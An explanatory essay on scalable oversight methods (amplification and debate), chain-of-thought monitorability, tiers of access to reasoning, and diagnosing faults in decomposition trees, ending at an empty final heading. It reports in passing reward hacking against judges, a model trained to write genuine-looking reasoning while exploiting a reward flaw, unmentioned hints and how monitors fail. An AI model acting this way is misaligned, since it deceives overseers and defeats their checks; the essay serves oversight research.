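# Inspecting the intermediate reasoning in debate and amplification

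## How amplification and debate work

Amplification and debate are methods of scalable oversight, in which a weaker overseer supervises a more capable AI system on questions the overseer cannot answer or check unaided. Both came out of OpenAI in 2018. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of a model answer them, and the person combines the answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue over the answer and a weaker judge picks the winner. Each method produces written steps between the question and the answer, which an overseer can read at least while the method is running.

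### Answers a human cannot judge directly

Training a model requires some way of scoring what it does. In Go the score comes from the rules, and in photo labelling it can come from a person who does the task or checks the result. Christiano and colleagues consider tasks "beyond human scale", such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person can give an opinion on the designs, but it may be far from the best one available. Waiting to see how the built system performs would give better evidence, but each data point would take ten years. Developers may therefore be tempted to train on a proxy such as user satisfaction, and a model that optimises hard for satisfaction may learn to hide problems or manipulate the people who fill in the ratings.

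Outputs can also be too long to judge easily. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that one contract does what the client wanted, so even a single training label would be too expensive. On some questions, extra time would not help much. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. They lack clear criteria for success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how strongly a set of experiments supports the claim that the next AI system is safe. If developers train a model on human approval of such work, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers fail to notice.

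Both methods reduce what the human has to judge. The contract case uses a rudimentary form of debate, in which a second AI system looks for a flaw and shows the lawyer the few lines that contain it. The lawyer decides only whether those lines go against the client's intent. With amplification, the lawyer might instead ask separate copies of a model what each part of the contract commits the client to and whether any two parts conflict, then draw a conclusion from the replies. It is less clear whether either method reduces the human's task enough. Bowkis and colleagues point out that splitting a task helps only where people can judge the pieces more reliably than the whole, and they regard the extent to which this holds for AI safety research as an open question.

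### The amplification loop

H is the human expert and X is the model in training. Amplify^H(X) stands for H working with several copies of X. To answer a question Q, H thinks of a subquestion Q1 that would help, and a copy of X returns an answer A1. H then thinks of the next subquestion, and this continues for a fixed number k of rounds before H gives the final answer A.

For example, suppose Q is 47 × 36. H asks one copy of X for 47 × 30 and gets 1410, asks another copy for 47 × 6 and gets 282, and then adds the two results.

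```
47 × 36 = 1692           H adds 1410 and 282
├── 47 × 30 = 1410       a copy of X answers
└── 47 × 6  = 282        a copy of X answers
```

This tree of subquestions and subanswers is called the decomposition. Its two lower entries are leaves, which are subquestions that X answers without splitting them further. Christiano and colleagues store the exchange as a transcript, τ = (Q, Q1, A1, ..., Qk, Ak, A). Here k is 2, and the transcript is (47 × 36, 47 × 30, 1410, 47 × 6, 282, 1692).

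Training runs four processes side by side:

1. Sample a question, let Amplify^H(X) answer it, and store the transcript with every decision H made.
2. Train a second model, H', to predict those decisions: which subquestions H asks and what final answer H gives.
3. Sample more questions and let Amplify^H'(X) answer them, with H' now in the human's seat. Keep only the pairs (Q, A).
4. Train X by supervised learning on those pairs.

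H' is used to save human time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far less data than learning whole tasks. X is trained on the question and the final answer, and never sees how the question was split. In the multiplication example, it receives "47 × 36" and "1692", and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes, until it answers 1692. Training a model to give directly the answers that a longer written procedure would give is called distillation. X then goes back into the loop as a better assistant.

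At the start, X answers at random and H does all the work. X first learns to copy the simple answers H can give alone. H can then use X for simple questions and manage slightly harder ones, which X learns in turn, so Amplify^H(X) stays a little ahead of X. This process uses no answer key. The way H splits questions and recombines answers implicitly defines a good answer, and for the transit system that includes value judgements about costs and risks. The splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do 10% better than one copy alone, X still has something to learn from. The key assumption is that H can go on coordinating copies of X to beat a single copy, however good X becomes.

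Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, X is given a permutation σ of up to 64 elements and must compute where an element x lands after many applications of it. The decomposition halves the number of applications using σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)), with one extra application of σ when the power is odd. X learned all five puzzles, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the true answers, and used roughly twice the computation per question. The loop used the decomposer between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

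H in these experiments was a hand-coded program, so the results provide no evidence about whether people can split messy real questions, as the paper acknowledges. In October 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

The method's ideal is for X to imitate Amplify^H(X) perfectly. H consulting X would then amount to H consulting copies of H, each of whom could consult further copies, and so on. The person who received 47 × 30, for example, might ask someone else for 47 × 3 and append a zero. This limit is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* presents it as a tree of infinite depth, which trained models approximate only as far as each distillation step works. They can fall far short of it. An unlimited tree of people could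 play perfect chess by assigning every line of play to someone, but no model that has to answer quickly can do that.

### The debate game

In debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer (the two may agree). They take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. A judge then reads the question, answers and statements, and decides which agent wins. The game is zero-sum, and each agent tries to maximise its probability of winning. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to reward whichever agent said the most useful true thing.

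"AI safety via debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because switching concedes that Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. Many relevant facts never come up, such as the quality of the beaches or the Alaskan summer. The full justification for an answer is the tree of all points and counterpoints, which is too large to show anyone. A debate follows one path through that tree. The path is evidence about the rest of the tree because a strong opponent could have attacked any point and chose the ones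 on this path.

A debate about the multiplication can work the same way. Suppose Alice answers 1692 and Bob answers 1592. Alice splits the product into 47 × 30, which she says is 1410, and 47 × 6, which she says is 282. Bob accepts the split and the 1410, but says that 47 × 6 is 182. Alice replies that 40 × 6 alone is 240, which is already more than 182. The judge needs to check only 40 × 6, and gives Alice the win. The judge doesn't have to multiply 47 by 36, or check 47 × 30, because the debaters agreed on it.

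Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. The claim is doubtful wherever a liar can build an argument whose flaw the opponent cannot find.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports a first test using images. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, two agents, one honest and one lying, each committed to a digit and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest agent won 88.9% of the games. This result is encouraging, but the agents could only reveal real pixels, whereas agents debating in language can make false statements.

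Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments before human judges with no expertise in them. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer produced no improvement. Results were mixed when weaker language models were the judges, and in some settings their accuracy fell.

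Developers can also use the game as a training signal, which was its original purpose. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model played both a generator that wrote a solution and a critic that attacked it. A weaker model, kept frozen during training, judged each case by voting eight times. The generator's reward was the fraction of votes it received, and the critic's was the remaining fraction. Without the critic, the generator soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before for much longer, and peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%. The critic won nearly every round by writing more until the experimenters capped the length of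 critiques.

Newer debate designs make splitting questions part of the rules. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob may object that her case would fail if a few sub-claims were wrong. Otherwise he picks one sub-claim to contest, and the process repeats on that sub-claim until a human judges the last one. Suppose a conclusion is true if most papers in a field support it, and Alice reports that two thirds do. If the conclusion is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob then picks a paper at random from those she says support the conclusion, he has at least a one in four chance of getting one she misreported. He can try several times without having to read every paper.

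Debate and amplification work on the same kind of tree. Irving and colleagues, who found debate while trying to understand amplification better, explain the resemblance using the complexity class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, however long it takes. PSPACE can be defined equivalently by recursion of polynomial depth, which corresponds to amplification, or by adversarial games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate. For example, suppose the problem is to count the primes up to some enormous number. A recursive count halves the range, counts each half the same way and adds the results, so it must eventually visit every number. In the game, Alice states the count for the whole range and for the lower half, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at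 least one half is also false, and Bob picks a half with a false count. They repeat this on the half he picks until a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* describes the contrast in terms of slices of the tree. An amplification step takes a question and its immediate subquestions, while a debate follows one path from the top of the tree to the bottom. All of this assumes perfect play and an error-free judge, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy.

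In amplification, the human, or H' imitating the human, has to think of the useful subquestion, while in debate the agents find the point worth contesting. This gives debate a practical advantage when there are very many possible subquestions.

### Factored cognition and the supervision of steps

Both methods need hard questions to be divisible into smaller ones. Ought's primer *Factored Cognition* defines factored cognition as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. This idea often comes with the stronger hypothesis that any question can be split into easier ones whose answers settle it, and that the splitting can continue until a smart person could answer each question in fifteen minutes. That hypothesis is unproven, and although multiplication can be split this way, it is much less obvious that a judgement about a transit system or a safety case can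 be.

When a task can be split into steps, a trainer can choose where to give feedback. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives it on each reasoning step. For 47 × 36, a trainer using outcome supervision checks only the answer, 1692. With process supervision, the trainer also checks 47 × 30 = 1410, 47 × 6 = 282 and the addition. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) illustrates the appeal of process supervision with the question of whether iron supplements would help a particular person. A sensible process would be to define the question, search for studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people with a low risk of bias, discard those that fail, and synthesise the rest. One trusts the conclusion because the steps make sense, even without having seen the procedure succeed on many earlier patients. For long-range forecasts and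 policy decisions, such a record of outcomes either does not exist or arrives too late to be useful.

A training method can make a model's intermediate steps visible without supervising them. In the formal treatment in *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a learner under outcome supervision may observe every intermediate step but has no label for whether each step was correct. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) gives a practical example: every method it compared had the model write out its reasoning, but some of them gave feedback on the final answer alone. In the recent debate training by Kenton and colleagues, the generator writes a full solution and the critic may attack any line of it, but the judge is instructed to decide whether the final answer is correct. Both players also write a chain of thought (the reasoning text a language model produces before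 its answer), but the judge doesn't see it.

Where feedback is applied can make a measurable difference. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared scoring models by having each pick the best of 500 candidate solutions to mathematics problems. Scorers trained on step-by-step feedback chose better at every quantity of training data. Those trained by checking only the final answer did worst. The proposed explanation is that some solutions reach the correct answer through incorrect reasoning, and a final-answer check still rewards them.

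Amplification and debate sit at different points on this scale. Irving and colleagues observe that feedback in a debate concerns the whole game, whereas in amplification it comes step by step. Even in amplification, though, H' is the model that learns from the recorded steps, while X, the model the process is meant to produce, learns from questions and answers.

Once training is over, neither method has to leave a trail. Irving and colleagues note that in use it is enough to stop when the agents have stated their answers, and a trained X simply replies. Asked for 47 × 36, it outputs this:

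```
1692
```

The number is correct and matches the answer that came out of the tree and won the debate, but on its own it doesn't show an overseer how it was reached. The tree also showed 1410, 282 and the addition that joined them, while the debate showed the dispute over 47 × 6 and the fact that settled it.

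## What makes a reasoning step inspectable

A page of working alongside the "1692" would give an overseer something to inspect, but how much it helps depends on the page. The working may be in code, or too long to check. It may leave out whatever decided the matter, or the model may have added it after settling on the answer. A step is inspectable when it meets five conditions:

1. Recorded: the step appears in a record that the overseer can obtain.
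2. Readable: a person or a model can follow it.
3. Checkable: someone can find out whether it is correct at an acceptable cost.
4. Complete: the record leaves out nothing that mattered to the answer.
5. Used: the answer depended on the step.

Any one of these can fail while the rest hold. In the amplification loop, for example, H' generates its subquestions in plain text, and the answer does come from adding the replies. But the loop saves only the question and the answer, so nobody can inspect the subquestions later.

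Encoding the same tree in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters, digits and symbols, would lose no information, but hardly anyone could read it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores legibility and coverage separately. The legibility score, from 0 to 4, measures whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning unaided. The coverage score measures whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A chain of thought in a language the user doesn't know can score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. Counting only hard problems they had solved, five models from 2025 averaged above 97% of the maximum for legibility and above 95% for coverage, as graded by a language model.

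A clear statement is uncheckable when there is no practical way to test it. Suppose a copy of X answers one leaf of the transit question with "a station at the hospital would attract 9,000 extra riders a day within ten years". H can understand that sentence, and the final recommendation may depend on it, but H could only be sure it was true by building the station and waiting up to ten years.

Completeness is harder to judge from the text alone. If a prompt mentions that an expert favours one option in a multiple-choice question, the model may write sound reasoning that does influence its choice, but never mention that the expert's view was decisive. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cite earlier experiments in which language models frequently followed such hints without mentioning them. Reasoning with this omission could still get a high coverage score,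 since a reader could still get from the text to the answer. Emmons and colleagues state that their scores do not measure whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning.

A record can also be complete yet contain steps that did not affect the answer, and close reading is not enough to establish which steps did. Suppose a model writes that it remembers 47 × 36 as 1692, then adds 1410 and 282, but would have answered 1692 whatever the sum came to. An overseer who checks the addition has not checked what produced the answer. Du and colleagues found a step of this kind in a solution to a competition geometry problem. They restarted the model repeatedly from points before and after each step and counted how often it reached its original answer. One self-check, on whether the problem had been set up wrongly, left that rate unchanged. A later one, almost identical in wording, uncovered a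 sign error in the position of a point and raised the rate from about 52% to about 94%. Language models that had to pick out the important steps from the text alone beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the achievable score.

Completeness and use together come close to what researchers call faithfulness, which means that written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, the research organisation behind the factored cognition primer, calls reasoning authentic when it is legible, complete and causally responsible for the conclusion. His definition covers readability, completeness and use, but leaves out recording and checkability. Recording is easy to take for granted when a model reasons in writing. Omitting checkability matters more, because an argument for a transit design could be authentic in his sense and still depend on a ridership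 forecast that nobody can test.

Stuhlmüller hopes to achieve authenticity through factored cognition, in which each step is done without the larger context. A helper that sees only 47 × 30 cannot be swayed by an expert's opinion in the original question, and can affect the answer only through the number it sends back. This protection depends on how developers train the helpers. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a system that plays Go, chess and shogi. One of its three networks takes a state and an action and outputs the next state, as a model of the game would. Training adjusts all three networks jointly to predict rewards, so the "states" that pass between them need not correspond to anything a player would recognise. Likewise, if developers trained the helpers in an amplification tree only to make the final answer correct, "1410" could become a private signal that no longer meant the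 product of 47 and 30.

### Verifying an answer without its reasoning

Here, an answer is verifiable if someone can check it without seeing the reasoning behind it. For example, a reader can confirm that 47 × 36 is 1692 without seeing the tree, by dividing 1692 by 36 to get 47.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person with limited time can verify a language model's claim by questioning the model. They borrow from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. In their running example, a conference organiser wants to know whether a schedule from a language model has conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organiser lists the J requirements that a conflict-free schedule must meet, such as Lee's keynote and panel not overlapping. In each round, the organiser draws a requirement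 at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, each draw has at least a 1/J chance of picking a requirement it violates, and the model can't change the recorded times used to check it.

Passed checks build up evidence. Let q be an upper limit on how often a false claim passes a correctly performed check, which here is 1 − 1/J. Let c be a lower limit on how often the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes the check, as the person actually performs it, with probability at most

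p = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/p. The organiser accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerable risk of accepting a false claim, and rejects it if a check fails or the rounds run out first.

For a false claim, this rule keeps the probability of acceptance at or below δ, provided that the limits q and c hold for every strategy the model might adopt, including attempts to confuse the person. Guaranteeing a minimum probability of accepting a true claim also requires that an honest model answer each question adequately with probability at least a, that a correctly performed check never fail an adequate answer, and that the evidence be able to reach 1/δ within the available rounds. If reaching 1/δ takes K rounds, the person accepts the true claim with probability at least (ac)^K. Extra rounds therefore protect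 against false claims but also give a true claim more chances to fail.

These conditions are hard to meet. If a schedule breaks one of its 20 requirements and the organiser never slips, the probability p that it passes a random check is 0.95, and it takes 59 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting it below 5%. Going through all 20 requirements once would be quicker and would settle the question. Random checks are more useful when each one has a high chance of catching an error. To test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, a person can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. A wrong C passes this test at most half the time. In a worked example by Zhang and colleagues, five such tests limit the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%. If a person who occasionally slips spends the same total effort multiplying the matrices directly, the limit is 6.2%,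 which is above the 5% target. The comparison depends on assumed figures for mental load, and halving the figure for direct multiplication brings that method within the target too.

The organiser learns that the schedule works, but not how the model made it. For a schedule, that may be enough. But the result covers only statements that are definitely true or false, and each application needs its own limit on false passes. For a choice between two transit designs, nobody has a complete list of requirements to draw from, so an overseer has to rely heavily on the steps behind the recommendation.

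### What monitors and interpretability researchers look for

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) define monitorability as how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. They argue that most practical purposes don't require faithfulness. For example, a monitor looking for a program that cheats on its tests needs the chain of thought to reveal the cheating, but doesn't need a guarantee that every step was correct or contributed to the answer.

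Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, express this mathematically. Let X be the prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the output and Y the property of interest, such as whether the code cheats. The mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much Z reveals about Y to someone who already knows X. Even an ideal monitor gains at most √(2 I(Y; Z | X)) in accuracy from reading the chain of thought as well as the prompt. What Z reveals about the output splits into two parts:

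I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The last term is information about the output that has no bearing on the property. For example, a chain of thought could show which sorting algorithm a program will use without helping the monitor tell whether the program cheats. Text must therefore be informative about the output for a monitor to gain anything from it, but this is not sufficient. The text need not have produced the output, since an explanation written afterward can also be informative.

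According to Anwar and colleagues, real monitors fall short of the ideal when they misjudge what output the text will lead to (the information gap), or when they know the output but misjudge the property they are checking for (elicitation error). If a model writes in a private code, using the same model as the monitor removes the information gap, so the text could be monitorable even though no human can read it. Training can also make readable text misleading. The same researchers trained a model on hard mathematics problems with a flaw that rewarded any negative answer, and they also rewarded the model for satisfying a monitor. It learned to write reasoning that looked genuine, followed by an answer that exploited the flaw.

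Interpretability means understanding what happens inside the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *CoT Is Not Explainability* that written rationales are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. By studying a model's activations (the temporary internal values it computes while handling an input), researchers might work out how it adds two numbers even if it never writes the addition down. Conversely, an overseer can check that 47 × 30 = 1410 without knowing how X computed it. Amplification relies on this separation between checking a result and understanding how it was computed. H treats each leaf as a black box and needs only its output to be right, so inspection always stops at some level of detail.

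### Four tiers of access

What an overseer can conclude depends partly on what they can see. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four tiers, ordered by closeness to the computation:

- Tier I is the internal computation, including activations and the causal pathways through them.
- Tier II is the raw reasoning trace, meaning the unedited chain of thought.
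- Tier III is a processed trace, such as a summary or a filtered version.
- Tier IV is the explanation that the user finally sees.

Each move away from Tier I can lose or distort information. A summary may drop the hesitations and corrections that a monitor needs to judge the model's confidence, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

Customers of AI companies may get no further than Tier III. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tells programmers that the thinking text they receive is a summary, never the raw chain of thought. Many of its models return no thinking text by default. Anthropic's documentation page *Extended thinking* adds that a different model from the one doing the reasoning writes the summary. The developer may therefore have a record of a reasoning step that the customer cannot see.

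An inspector can see a tier without knowing what it is evidence of. Li and colleagues ran two case studies in which evidence of faithfulness and evidence of monitorability diverged. One used 200 tasks in which DeepSeek-14B, an openly available reasoning model, examined code for security vulnerabilities. They trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's activations whether its written analysis contained a given step, such as identifying a vulnerability. The classifiers worked well, but so did classifiers given only the text, so the result showed little about the model's computation.

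The researchers then held the model's activations at their average value along the direction associated with identifying a vulnerability, which changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Doing the same along each of five random directions changed between 5 and 11 verdicts. The first intervention also removed the identification step from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained it. This is some causal evidence that the written step reflected the model's computation, though both effects are close to the usual threshold of statistical significance.

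Next, a jury of three OpenAI models judged whether the analyses were correct. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and even the reference answer. On DeepSeek-14B's analyses, it chose the right label (correct, partially correct or incorrect) 42% of the time, while choosing "correct" every time would have scored 53%. Across three models' analyses, it labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. In one incorrect analysis, DeepSeek-14B argued that null characters inside a string would make strlen, a C function that measures length, underestimate the space that two copying functions needed. All three functions stop at the same null character, so the overflow cannot happen that way. The jury accepted the argument and two human reviewers rejected it, so these monitors failed to check a written step that an expert could check.

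The jury's scores probably understate what monitors can do, since the test set was designed to include a high share of cases that monitors get wrong. A jury drawn from three companies also did better on the simpler task of separating correct analyses from all others, scoring 71% against a baseline of 53% for DeepSeek-14B. Stronger monitors may well close the gap, but that would not show that the reasoning was faithful, as the other case study illustrates.

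In one experiment, DeepSeek-14B answered 398 multiple-choice questions with and without a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong option. With the statement, it chose the professor's option 112 times, including on 48 questions it had answered correctly without the statement. A GPT-5.4 monitor then correctly sorted a balanced sample of 22 cases into swayed and unswayed answers. However, the monitor had the answer key, and a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well. The researchers also tried seven times to find a compact site in the model where restoring activations from the run without the professor would undo the influence, but no result held up under further testing. The model mentioned the professor in 73% of the traces from the selected cases, but this does not show that it described the hint's effect accurately.

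Li and colleagues therefore want each claim about oversight to come with a "licensing statement". The statement marks each of three links as supported, unsupported or assumed. These are the links from the computation to the trace, from the trace to the answer, and from the trace and answer to the monitor's verdict. In the professor study, only the last link, to the monitor's verdict, has support. A university could use the monitor to flag swayed answers in cases like those tested, but it could not present the trace to students as an account of how the model reached its answer.

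### Applying the tiers to trees and debates

Li and colleagues consider a single model that reasons in text. Amplification and debate involve several parties, so a document's tier depends on whose reasoning the overseer wants to inspect. In the table, the tiers refer to the combined system's reasoning for amplification and the debaters' reasoning for debate.

| Tier | Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|---|
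| I: internal computation | Activations of X while it answers a leaf, and of H' while it picks a subquestion | Activations of the debaters |
| II: raw trace | The full transcript of subquestions and subanswers, with any chain of thought the copies wrote | The debaters' private chains of thought |
| III: processed trace | The top of the tree, with a summary in place of the lower branches | A summary of those chains of thought |
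| IV: explanation | The final answer with a short justification | The statements addressed to the judge |

An amplification transcript is an unusually good raw trace of the combined system, because the copies of X can influence the answer only through the text they return. The trace is weakest at H, who may already know the product and ignore both replies, and it doesn't show why H split 36 into 30 and 6. The reply "1410" is also only the output of the copy of X that answered 47 × 30. If that copy reasoned in writing first, its raw trace is a separate document, which the tree may not include.

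As evidence of the debaters' reasoning, a debate transcript belongs in Tier IV, though it also looks like a raw trace. The debaters write it to persuade a judge, after they have stated their answers. The exchange over 47 × 6 can therefore explain why the judge chose Alice, but it doesn't record how Alice arrived at 1692. The judge in the debate training by Kenton and colleagues works entirely at this level.

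Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. Irving and colleagues designed debate so that the judge would not have to trust either debater, and 40 × 6 is 240 regardless of why Alice brought it up. An overseer who suspects that a debater is concealing something needs to see its chain of thought or its activations. If a distilled X replies only "1692", its activations are the only other evidence of how it got there, and any justification it gives when asked is a new Tier IV explanation.

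## Finding the fault in a written decomposition

Suppose the amplification tree returns 1682 for 47 × 36, which is ten too low. At least two different trees give that answer:

```
47 × 36 = 1682           H adds 1410 and 272 correctly
├── 47 × 30 = 1410       correct
└── 47 × 6  = 272        wrong

47 × 36 = 1682           H adds 1410 and 282 wrongly
├── 47 × 30 = 1410       correct
└── 47 × 6  = 282        correct
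```

In the upper tree, a copy of X got a leaf wrong, and in the lower tree, H made a mistake in the addition. More practice at small products would help X but wouldn't improve H's addition. An overseer who sees only the answer 1682 can mark it wrong but can't tell which of these problems to fix.

Faults in a written decomposition fall into four classes:

- Bad split: the subquestions do not fit the question. H splits 36 into 30 and 8, gets 1410 and 376, adds them correctly and answers 1786.
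- Wrong leaf: X gives a wrong answer to a subquestion it answers directly, such as 272 for 47 × 6.
- Wrong combination: the subanswers are right, but H draws the wrong answer from them, as in 1410 + 282 = 1682.
- Omitted question: the subquestions are sensible, but one that would have changed the answer is missing. H asks for 47 × 30, forgets the remaining 6, and answers 1410.

Bad splits and omissions are easy to spot in multiplication, because the parts of 36 have to add up to 36. The transit question has no such test, so a tree that compares two designs on construction cost and ridership can look complete even if it omits maintenance costs.

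Correct answers to the subquestions do not guarantee a correct final answer. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Press and colleagues that language models got about 40% of composite questions wrong even when they answered every subquestion correctly. Bad decompositions also do harm. The survey *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes a study of about 10,000 runs by AI agents (language models that act by calling tools), which found that a poorly specified plan did more harm than having no plan.

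### Searching the tree

A tree lets an inspector look for a fault without reading everything:

1. Start at a node whose answer is wrong.
2. Check the answers of its children.
3. If a child is wrong, move to that child and return to step 2.
4. If all the children are right, the fault is at the node itself. Redo the combination. If that doesn't fix the answer, the split was bad or a question is missing.
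5. If the node has no children, it is a wrong leaf.

A tree with three children per node and six levels has 3⁶ = 729 leaves, but the inspector makes at most three checks per level, or 18 in all. A seventh level would triple the leaves to 2,187 and add at most three checks. In general, a tree with b children per node and depth d has bᵈ leaves, and the search takes at most b × d checks.

The saving depends on the inspector being able to judge subanswers, and the hardest ones come first. Each of the three answers just below the top rests on 243 leaves. For the transit system, one of them might be that the first design would attract more riders, which is nearly as hard to judge as the original question. An inspector who can judge only leaves and single combinations can't tell which branch contains the fault, and in the worst case must check all 729 leaves and all 364 combinations. In debate,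 an opponent chooses the branch, as when Bob picks the half of the range whose prime count is false. But a dishonest debater may build an argument whose flaw the opponent can't find either.

The search also finds only one fault. If two children are wrong, an inspector who follows one misses the other. The inspector therefore has to correct the faulty step, recompute the answers above it, and see whether the top answer is now right.

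Large trees are likely to contain faults even when each step is reliable. If an answer requires all n steps to be right, and each is independently right with probability p, the chance that they are all right is pⁿ. For 100 steps at 99%, this is about 0.37. For the 729 leaves alone, it is about 0.0007, and each leaf would have to be right about 99.9% of the time to give a 50% chance that all of them are right. Trees can do better if they tolerate some errors, for instance by putting the same subquestion to several copies of X and taking the majority answer. This helps less when the copies share a weakness and make the same mistake.

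### Diagnosing errors about medical trials

Reppert and colleagues at Ought gave an early demonstration of this kind of diagnosis on real questions. Ought's research assistant, Elicit, answers questions about scientific papers. One task was to say whether a randomised controlled trial had used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. Elicit's existing method had a selection step, in which a ranking model picked the one paragraph that looked most relevant, and a generation step, in which a language model answered from that paragraph. This method classified 71% of 48 test trials correctly, and it described the placebo correctly in 25% of 20 trials that had used one.

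To find where the errors arose, the team built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), an open-source trace viewer for programs that make many calls to language models. ICE records each step's inputs and outputs, including the full prompts. A developer can expand the steps as a tree, compare all uses of one step in a table, or open a single step to see its inputs, outputs and source code.

The existing method misclassified 14 trials. All 14 had used a placebo, and each time the selection step had missed the passage that said so most clearly. In ten cases the chosen paragraph held no evidence of a placebo. In the other four it mentioned a placebo without fully describing it, and the generation step failed to conclude that the trial had used one. For a trial of vitamin C in patients with sepsis, the selection step returned a paragraph comparing the vitamin C group with the placebo group.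 The paper described the placebo, an infusion of dextrose in water, elsewhere. A careful reader could have told from the comparison alone that the trial had a placebo, so in such cases the generation step was partly at fault.

The team then built a larger decomposition with two branches. In one, the model listed the trial's arms (the groups receiving different treatments), then judged whether any looked like a placebo arm and whether participants could tell which arm they were in. In the other, the model judged whether each paragraph indicated a placebo, and its answers were pooled. Classification accuracy rose from 71% to 98%. For descriptions, the team had the model answer from several highly ranked paragraphs instead of one, and accuracy rose from 25% to 65%.

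The traces also showed that one of the two branches contributed almost nothing. Whenever the branch about trial arms found a likely placebo, it also found that participants might be able to tell, so it returned "unclear". Nearly all the improvement in classification came from reading every paragraph. The developers would have had no reason to suspect this from the 98% alone.

A much simpler program did almost as well at classification. It looked for words such as "open-label" and "placebo" and got 94% of trials right, two fewer than the full decomposition. This fits the diagnosis, since the program also searched the whole paper, but it makes the classification result weak evidence for elaborate decompositions. The decomposition had a clearer advantage in describing placebos, since the keyword program described only 10% of them correctly.

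A second task was to report how well participants in each arm of a trial had adhered to the treatment. The existing method was right on 53% of 135 arms. Of its 64 errors, 51 were false negatives, where it reported no information on adherence although the paper contained some. All 51 came from the selection step. To test the generation step, the team replaced the selector with an oracle that always supplies the right passages, and accuracy rose to 77%.

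If selection had been the only fault in those 51 answers, fixing it should have raised accuracy to about 90%. The shortfall in the oracle result suggests that a second fault, in generation, lay behind some of them. The model often reported a paper's general remark that adherence was good but left out the figures that followed. The team improved the selection step and showed the model examples of good answers, which brought accuracy to 70%. False negatives fell from 51 to 18, but false positives rose from 6 to 12. The same decomposition raised accuracy from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers, so the repairs were not specific to medicine.

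The developers had the correct answers throughout this work. Two contract workers drafted each reference answer for the medical tasks, and an Ought employee finalised it, often after substantial changes. The developers therefore knew which top answers were wrong before they opened a trace, and could look up what a step should have found. Someone overseeing a more capable system may not know either of these things. The study shows that written steps help people debug a procedure when they can already tell which of its results are wrong, but it did not test whether people can find faults without that knowledge.

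### Automated failure attribution

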